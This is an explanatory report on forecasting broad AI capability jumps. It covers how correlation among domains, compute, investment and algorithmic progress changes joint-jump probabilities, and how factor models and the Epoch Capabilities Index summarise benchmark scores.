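# Correlated AI metrics and the probability of a broad capability jump

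## What is a broad capability jump, and why can't separate odds be multiplied?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence through dozens of time series. Some measure what developers put into a model, such as money and computing power, and others measure how well the model performs on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Most of these series climb fairly steadily, but occasionally one rises much faster than usual. A *broad capability jump* is a period, usually a year, in which most of a stated set of capabilities rise this quickly.

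Multiplying the separate probabilities of a jump in each capability gives the probability of such a year only if the capabilities jump independently. AI capabilities have much in common, because a handful of companies train the leading models on similar chips and the same model is tested on all of them. Ignoring this can make the answer wrong by a factor of millions.

### Inputs, efficiency and outputs

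The best-documented input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

Developers also find better algorithms, data and training techniques, which let them reach a fixed level of performance with less compute. These savings are usually called algorithmic progress, as in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. One Epoch AI estimate, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that the required compute halves about every eight months. Other methods give very different numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts the later stages of training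 and estimates a 16- to 60-fold saving each year.

Most people mean outputs when they talk about capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Each benchmark becomes less useful as models approach full marks, so Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to combine many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI chose the index's arbitrary units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

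METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months over the whole record and every three to four months more recently. *METR Time Horizons* converts these rates to about 3.3-fold and tenfold growth a year.

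Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the output least like the others. It is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for it as a common measure across developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A company could therefore use that stage to raise its benchmark scores substantially without changing its log-perplexity.

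### Jumps and trend breaks

These series have incompatible units, so comparing leaps across them requires a common unit. In its study of sudden advances in older technologies, the research group AI Impacts used years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

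The same calculation can be done with the residual, the part of an observation that the trend does not explain. The trend predicted 610 and the measure reached 800, so the residual is 190 units. Dividing that by two units a year again gives 95 years. A jump is therefore a one-off rise well above a series' own earlier trend, with its size measured by converting the residual into years.

AI Impacts records only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, a threshold that suits ships and bridges but is too coarse for AI. Even the 2007 leap in computer chess that AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses as its example was a bit over five years, and the ECI data go back only to 2022. Since late 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a one-year jump would put a model 14 points above the trend line, and beating the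 old record by two points is about seven weeks of ordinary progress.

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope. A jump alone moves the series to a higher line with the same slope, so its lead over the old trend stays constant, whereas after a break the lead keeps growing. A break can happen without any single model standing far above its predecessor. OpenAI's log-perplexity is a clear example. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a two-part line to the company's figures. On that line, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

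A one-off jump and a faster trend can also arrive together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that a new superconducting material in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of its trend, and that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper in three of the four measures it examined.

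### The same score on different trends

All of this depends on the phrase "earlier trend", and the trend is partly a matter of choice. For example, an invented index of coding ability might start at 100 and stand at 106, 112, 118, 138, 158 and 178 at the end of each following year. It rose 20 points in the last year, and whether that is a jump depends on which earlier years we compare it with.

| Years that define the trend | Points a year | Worth of the last 20 points | Size of jump |
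|---|---|---|---|
| The first three | 6 | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| All five before the last | 11.6 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| The two before the last | 20 | 1 year | none |

If a jump means at least one extra year of progress, 178 is a jump relative to the first line but not the other two. AI Impacts' rule of thumb for such cases is to start a new trend at the third point of a faster run. By that rule, 138 was the surprise and 178 fits the new trend. But the rule needs three points, so someone looking at 138 on the day it came out could not have known whether it was a jump or the first point of a new slope.

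The size of a jump in years depends on the shape of the trend it is measured against. AI Impacts counted eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876 when it used the usual straight or exponential trends, but none when it used a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential one. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

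Current AI data are similarly ambiguous. In November 2026, dprkay, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models with several trend lines (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR had argued against reading the scores as only a jump. dprkay found that the scores fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

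Measuring in years does not remove the problem of scale either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A horizon that doubles every seven months is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary one, so a straight trend fitted on the ordinary axis will produce jumps that do not appear on the logarithmic one. The idea of a jump is still useful, but a forecaster has to fix the scale, the trend and the threshold before the new scores come in, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a line that gives the preferred answer.

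### What makes a jump broad

Defining a broad jump also requires deciding which domains count, how many of them must jump, and within what period. Readers can check a claim that four of six named domains jumped within one calendar year, but not a claim that "AI leapt ahead across the board."

Whether a capability jump counts as broad depends heavily on which domains are on the list. When Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model led the general index with 166 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but its 164 on the software engineering version was behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A list weighted towards mathematics would therefore have shown a new record, unlike one weighted towards software. General indexes can also disagree, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's and Epoch AI's differ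 because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), while Epoch AI's relies on mathematics at the high end.

Several metrics can record the same advance, which makes a jump look broader than it is. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of ten years or more in its 38 historical series, but only 63 separate events caused them. Columbus's second voyage alone produced three, by setting records for carrying passengers, messages and military payloads across the Atlantic. Jumps on six coding benchmarks would give the same false impression of breadth. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up in its own analysis concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts and no outside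 tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed one.

### Six domains at 5% each

Suppose, for illustration, that six domains each have a 5% chance of a jump in any given year. Each 5% is a marginal probability, the chance that one domain jumps regardless of whether the others do. The chance that several jump in the same year is a joint probability.

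A 5% chance of a jump in each of the six domains in a given year doesn't determine the chance that all six jump that year. If the domains are independent, that chance is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. If they always jump together, it is 5%, which is 3.2 million times as high.

In general, the probability that all the domains jump is the chance that the first jumps, times the chance that the second jumps *given that the first has*, times the chance that the third jumps given that both have, and so on. Independence is the special case in which earlier jumps make no difference and every factor stays at 5%. If the domains are even fairly loosely connected, multiplying their separate odds gives far too low an answer. For example, if each factor after the first were 50%, the product would be 0.05 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.16%, which is 100,000 times the independent answer.

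Without an assumption about how the domains are connected, the marginals only set limits on the chance that all six jump. That chance cannot exceed the smallest marginal, here 5%, because any year in which all six jump is also a year in which that one domain jumps. To get the lower limit, add the marginals and subtract one less than the number of domains, using zero if the result is negative. Here that is 0.3 − 5, so the lower limit is zero. Assuming independence gives one value within this range, and there is no particular reason to treat it as the cautious choice.

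| In a given year | Independent domains | Domains that always jump together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of jumps | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| At least one domain jumps | 26.5% | 5% |
| Exactly one domain jumps | 23.2% | 0% |
| At least four domains jump | 0.0086% | 5% |
| All six jump | 0.0000016% | 5% |

In a thousand years of records from either of these two worlds, each of the six domains would jump in about 50 of the years. Someone who studied the domains one at a time would find the same six rates in both worlds and could not tell which world the records came from. The worlds differ only in whether the jumps happen in the same years. The marginal rates don't show this, even if each 5% is estimated more precisely.

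If a broad jump means that at least four of six domains jump in the same year, its maximum annual probability is slightly higher than 5%. The domains average 0.3 jumps per year in total under any form of dependence, and each broad year includes at least four jumps, so at most 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of years can be broad. Reaching that limit would require exactly four domains to jump in every broad year, in rotating combinations, and no domain to jump in any other year. This pattern is unrealistic, but it shows that perfect lockstep does not always give the highest probability of a broad jump.

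The effect of a longer forecast period also depends on how closely the domains are connected. Over two years instead of one, each domain's chance of at least one jump rises from 5% to 9.75%, if the years are independent of each other. If the domains always jump together, the chance that all six jump within the period also rises from 5% to 9.75%. If the domains are independent, that chance rises about 55-fold but remains below one in a million. A forecast of a broad jump "within a couple of years" is therefore a materially weaker claim than one about a single year, and how much weaker depends on the connection between domains, which the forecaster is unsure about.

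If each domain's 5% yearly chance of a jump stays fixed, moving from independence towards lockstep makes broad jumps more likely but years with *any* jump rarer. With six independent domains, 26.5% of years contain at least one jump (1 − 0.95⁶). If the domains move in lockstep, all their jumps fall in the same 5% of years. The share of years with any jump can range from 5% to 30%. It reaches 30% if no two domains ever jump in the same year, perhaps because developers can push on only one at a time.

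A long period without jumps is therefore little reassurance that a broad jump won't happen. Suppose each of the six domains has a one in twenty chance of jumping in any year. If the domains were independent, the probability of ten years without a jump in any of them would be about 5%. If they always jumped together, that probability would be about 60%, and the chance of all six jumping in the eleventh year would still be one in twenty.

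## Why do investment, compute and algorithmic progress move together?

Whether capabilities jump in the same year depends partly on whether their causes also jump together. AI developers spend money on chips, use the chips to train models and run research experiments, and use the results to train the next models more efficiently. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. A change anywhere in this loop can affect investment, compute and algorithmic progress, but the effects are often delayed and much smaller than the original change.

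*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The combined elasticity of several links in a row is the product of their individual elasticities. If three links each had an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise at the start would become a rise of about 1.25% at the end. One weak link can therefore prevent changes in the series before it from having much effect on the series after it, even when every other link is strong.

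### From money to chips

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

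Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. The delay is longer when no data centre is ready for the chips, and in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

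A company can get compute faster by renting it. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built. Deals like this move compute from one developer to another without adding to the total, so one company's training compute can rise sharply while world capacity stays on trend.

A short disruption also has little effect on world compute capacity, because capacity accumulates over years. At 3.3-fold growth a year, it grows about 35% a quarter. If deliveries halved for one quarter, capacity would still grow about 17% and would end the quarter 13% below trend, or six weeks behind.

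### One pool of chips, two uses

Developers use the same chips for training and for research, and research takes most of them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the spending included trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. More chips therefore tend to mean both larger training runs and more experiments. Denain and Wu match spending to models released a quarter later, which is a rough guess at the delay between training and release.

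Experiments with new algorithms have also used more compute over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. We would expect this growth if research depended on compute, but it could also occur because researchers use whatever compute they have.

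Developers then have to build a useful result into a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that knows a rival's method needs perhaps three months for a new training run, plus time to find out what works.

### From better models back to money

Revenue has followed capability closely enough to pay for a growing share of this spending. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

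Compute spending can rise soon after revenue does. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed several large compute deals, and Epoch AI reported that its quarterly compute spending was set to double in the second quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

But developers have not had to wait for revenue before spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had costs of about $9.7 billion in 2025 and revenue of $4.5 billion, so outside money had to cover the difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect. Investors can keep compute growing through a poor year for products, but a change in their expectations could affect several developers at once.

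### Gains that appear only at scale

Compute and algorithmic progress are also linked more directly. Some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so the measured saving grows as developers scale up, even if nobody invents a new algorithm. This is called scale-dependent algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known earlier estimate, treats efficiency as depending only on the date, however much compute a developer has. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and each unit of size or data becomes more effective at a constant rate every year. The fit gave Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Ho and colleagues also tried versions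 in which the benefit of scale itself changed, and these fitted almost as well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind that estimate, which compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute over the period. They trained small transformers, the design behind current language models, and removed later refinements such as better optimisers and normalisation. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. At small scale, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by 7.9-fold together, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other untested changes still left the total below 100-fold.

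Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they increased the scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these results to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the growth trend for notable models. The leading models' compute grew faster than that trend.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
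|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, and both depend on scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total.

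Growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress when a new algorithm scales better than an old one. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−*a* with the old algorithm and *C*^−*b* with the new one, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match the new algorithm, the old one needs compute proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the factor by which the new algorithm reduces compute grows in proportion to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *b* is 35% larger than *a*, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this factor by about 2.2. A developer who keeps using the new algorithm and quadruples compute each year would then record efficiency gains of 62% a year relative to the old one.

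Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 63% a year when they compare a series of ever-larger transformers with LSTMs. When they compare the same series with ordinary transformers, they find no progress. Any estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to specify a reference algorithm, and a rise in training compute can increase both the compute metric and measured algorithmic progress at the same time.

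The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. The two scale-dependent changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, which is somewhat reassuring. Their study stops at 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

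*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer as compute-dependent. It puts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, in the same category, while Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving in compute. The data behind the ECI cannot resolve this disagreement, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few models spread over a wide enough range of compute to test for scale dependence.

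### What a compute slowdown would do

If algorithmic progress depends this much on compute, slower compute growth should slow AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this idea to forecast METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is in turn proportional to that of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon.

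A forecast based on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending was that models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than the plain trend implied. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The proportional relationship is more useful than the dates, which now look too late because horizons have recently grown much faster than the forecast assumed.

That relationship depends on a strong assumption. The main model treats experimental compute as the only research input, so neither more researchers nor AI speeding up AI research can make up for missing chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues allow human labour to replace some compute. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because, in their model, OpenAI's staff grows much more slowly than its compute.

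Historical data can't test the assumption very well. Compute and the horizon both grew at nearly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two series like that will correlate, whatever the cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay roughly the same. A single slope fitted both families well, but this tests only how training compute affects the horizon, not how experiments affect algorithms.

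By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance scarce compute would not hold back algorithmic progress. Barnett's catalogue gives this some support. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight Nvidia H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. These counts favor Forethought's view, since published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale.

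Barnett and Gundlach also measure different things. Barnett looks at the compute needed to develop an algorithm, and Gundlach at the compute the algorithm saves in training. The original transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the 352-fold saving applies to training runs over 300 times as large. An algorithm can take little compute to invent but enormous compute to be useful, so a chip shortage might not slow invention much and still reduce what developers gain from new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

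### When one error enters two series

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the part of a model's performance that compute does not explain. They estimate how much compute a reference algorithm would need to match the model's performance, then divide that by the compute the developer used. Economists similarly calculate productivity growth as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

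Because efficiency is calculated by dividing by compute, an error in the compute series causes an opposite error, by the same factor, in the efficiency series. Suppose a model performs as well as a reference algorithm would with 10²⁷ operations, and its developer used 10²⁶ operations to train it. The true efficiency is 10. An outside analyst who estimates the training run at 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the true figure, will calculate an efficiency of 5, half the true figure.

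Over many models, errors like this create a negative correlation between measured compute and measured efficiency. For example, if the true values vary independently around their trends, and the error in compute has the same variance as each of them, the measured correlation will be −0.5. A reader of those data might conclude that developers compensate for weak algorithms with more chips, even though the two are unrelated. The same error can hide a real positive correlation, which is worse for anyone trying to estimate the probability of a joint jump.

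Whitfill and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to estimate algorithmic progress, with a central estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Such estimates have probably become less reliable since 2024, because reliable figures for training compute have been scarce. This matters particularly for outliers. Todd suggested that Anthropic's Mythos may owe its lead to an unusually large training run. If so, an analyst who assumed a run of ordinary size would mistake the effect of the extra compute for a leap in algorithms.

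Developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can bias estimates of algorithmic progress even when the compute figures are correct. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simulated this with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when developers with better algorithms used more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they used less (a correlation of −0.5).

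Whitfill guesses that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, because controlled experiments find a much larger benefit from extra data than their fit does. That correction seems too large. Dividing their whole estimated rate by nine would imply only a threefold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured a nearly eightfold saving even in tiny models.

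### Two shocks compared

The effects of a cut in chip supply and of a new training method would move through the loop in opposite directions. The timings below are rough and combine the delays described above.

| Series | Chip deliveries fall | Developers find a better reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Price of renting chips | Rises almost at once | Rises later, if demand does |
| Working chip capacity | Below trend after one or two quarters | Little change for several quarters |
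| Training compute of new models | Below trend after two or three quarters | Changes only if developers choose larger runs |
| Measured algorithmic efficiency | Slows along with training compute | Jumps with the first model to use it |
| Benchmark scores of new models | Fall behind trend after about a year | Jump on release, mainly where a computer can check the answers |
| Log-perplexity | Improves more slowly in later base models | No direct change |
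| Revenue | Could go either way, with less to sell at higher prices | Rises over the following quarters |

Neither shock changes the scores of models that are already released. A better pretraining method would show up first in log-perplexity, which began to fall much faster in 2026.

The effects are also likely to differ greatly in size. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the ECI. If chip deliveries halved for one quarter and this made the next training run 13% smaller, the resulting model would score about one point lower, which is less than a month of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A cut lasting years would be more serious, but it would appear as a downward trend break.

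A developer would need about 8.6 times the expected training compute, or an equally effective method, to put a model a year above trend. Reasoning, which didn't require the world's chip supply to jump first, may have been such a method, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

### How loose the links are

Investment, compute and algorithmic progress can diverge a lot within a single year, but hardly at all over a decade.

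Developers can keep increasing their compute when chip production slows, because they can take a larger share of the existing supply. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10–15%. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. They would reach 80% in about five years. Even with a fixed amount of compute, companies could continue to do research and train new models.

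Developers can also shift compute within a fixed budget. Under OpenAI's 2024 split, doubling spending on final training runs would reduce spending on everything else by only about 11%. Training compute could therefore jump with no change in investment and a slight fall in research. Longer training runs have the same effect. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. This can't continue much longer, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and developers are likely to reach that point around 2027.

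Large investments respond slowly to good news. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will build in steps and check the returns before going further, and that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait. A breakthrough this year may cause a surge in chip capacity next year or the year after. The correlation within a calendar year could therefore be close to zero even if the causal connection is strong.

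The correlation between compute and algorithmic efficiency is weak evidence about joint jumps, because both have risen nearly every year and their levels will correlate almost perfectly. A forecaster needs the correlation between their *residuals*, or deviations from trend, which the long delays and fixed budgets both tend to weaken. Shared chips and shared investors are therefore a fairly poor reason to expect many capabilities to jump in the same year. A better reason is that a single training method can improve many skills in the same model, and all of those improvements appear when the model is released.

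## How much of the variation in benchmark scores does one factor explain?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as we would expect if a single training method can improve many skills in the same model. Researchers measure the strength of this pattern with a factor model, which splits each score into two parts. One part comes from a common factor, an unobserved quantity that affects every benchmark, and the other is specific to that benchmark. Estimates of the share of variation in scores that one factor explains range from about half to about 90%. Much of this range comes from differences in which models and benchmarks researchers include and how they process the scores.

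### A factor model for five models

A factor model starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, like this made-up one.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 55 |

The columns have different averages and spreads, so the analyst first standardises them, subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The model for the standardised scores is

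score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *λⱼ* × *fᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *fᵢ* is the model's position on the common factor, *λⱼ* is the benchmark's loading and *eᵢⱼ* is the specific part. The factor has a standard deviation of 1. A loading of 0.6 therefore means that a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should be 0.6 standard deviations above average on that benchmark.

Nobody observes the factor directly, so the analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. If the specific parts are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. In the table, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, mathematics and vision at 0.5, and coding and vision at 0.6. Multiplying the two correlations that involve mathematics and dividing by the third gives the square of the mathematics loading: 0.8 ×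 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, so the loading is 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.98 for coding and 0.61 for vision.

Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance, the spread of its scores across models, that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 67% for mathematics, 96% for coding and 38% for vision. The share of variance that a study reports for one factor is usually the average of these shares, which here is 67%. With more than three benchmarks, generally no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly, so software searches for the set that comes closest.

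Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the largest variance, then the one with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are called components. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. PCA doesn't separate shared variance from specific variance, so it tends to give a higher figure than a factor model. In the made-up table, the largest eigenvalue is 2.28 out of 3, or 76%, compared with the factor model's 67%.

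### How many factors to keep

Unrelated benchmarks can also correlate by chance, especially when there are few models. There are 120 ways to order the five coding scores above, and eight of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more with the mathematics scores. Analysts therefore need a rule for deciding which factors are more than noise.

Kaiser's rule, an old one, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which preserves the scores on each benchmark but breaks any connection between benchmarks, and then recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of shuffles, the analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. The analyst then compares the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first component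 that fails.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied both rules to nine models and six benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 3.73, above the shuffled threshold of 2.91. The next was 1.49, which passed Kaiser's rule, but 65% of the shuffled tables produced a larger one. Parallel analysis therefore kept one factor, while Kaiser's rule would have kept two.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three in 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Tasks that tested how well a model predicts text tended to load on the language modelling factor, an early sign that log-perplexity might not move with other capabilities. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor that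 explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight skills in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, although it used Kaiser's rule, as *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI also gives each model a single number, but it has to cope with a table that is mostly empty. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It also replaced the factor model's straight line with an S-shaped logistic curve, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%:

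expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
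|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark's slope determines how strongly its scores respond to capability, so it works roughly like a factor loading.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare the difficulty of two benchmarks when some models have been run on both. If the same models average 70% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that scores 50% on the second will receive a high ECI even if nobody has run that model on the first. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

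The original fit used least squares, which picks the one set of values with the smallest total squared error. In 2026 Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range as its ECI, with a 90% interval. The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes the noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the scale, so they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

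Both versions assume that one number is enough and don't test it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the assumption is false but keeps it for simplicity. The one-number model still fits fairly well, with its curves explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) instead fits four capabilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved some forecast dates by months or years. Modeling more capabilities may be more realistic, but the available scores don't determine them as firmly.

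### How closely benchmarks agree

The simplest evidence for a common factor is the correlation between pairs of benchmarks. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between each pair, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the two category figures, presumably by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

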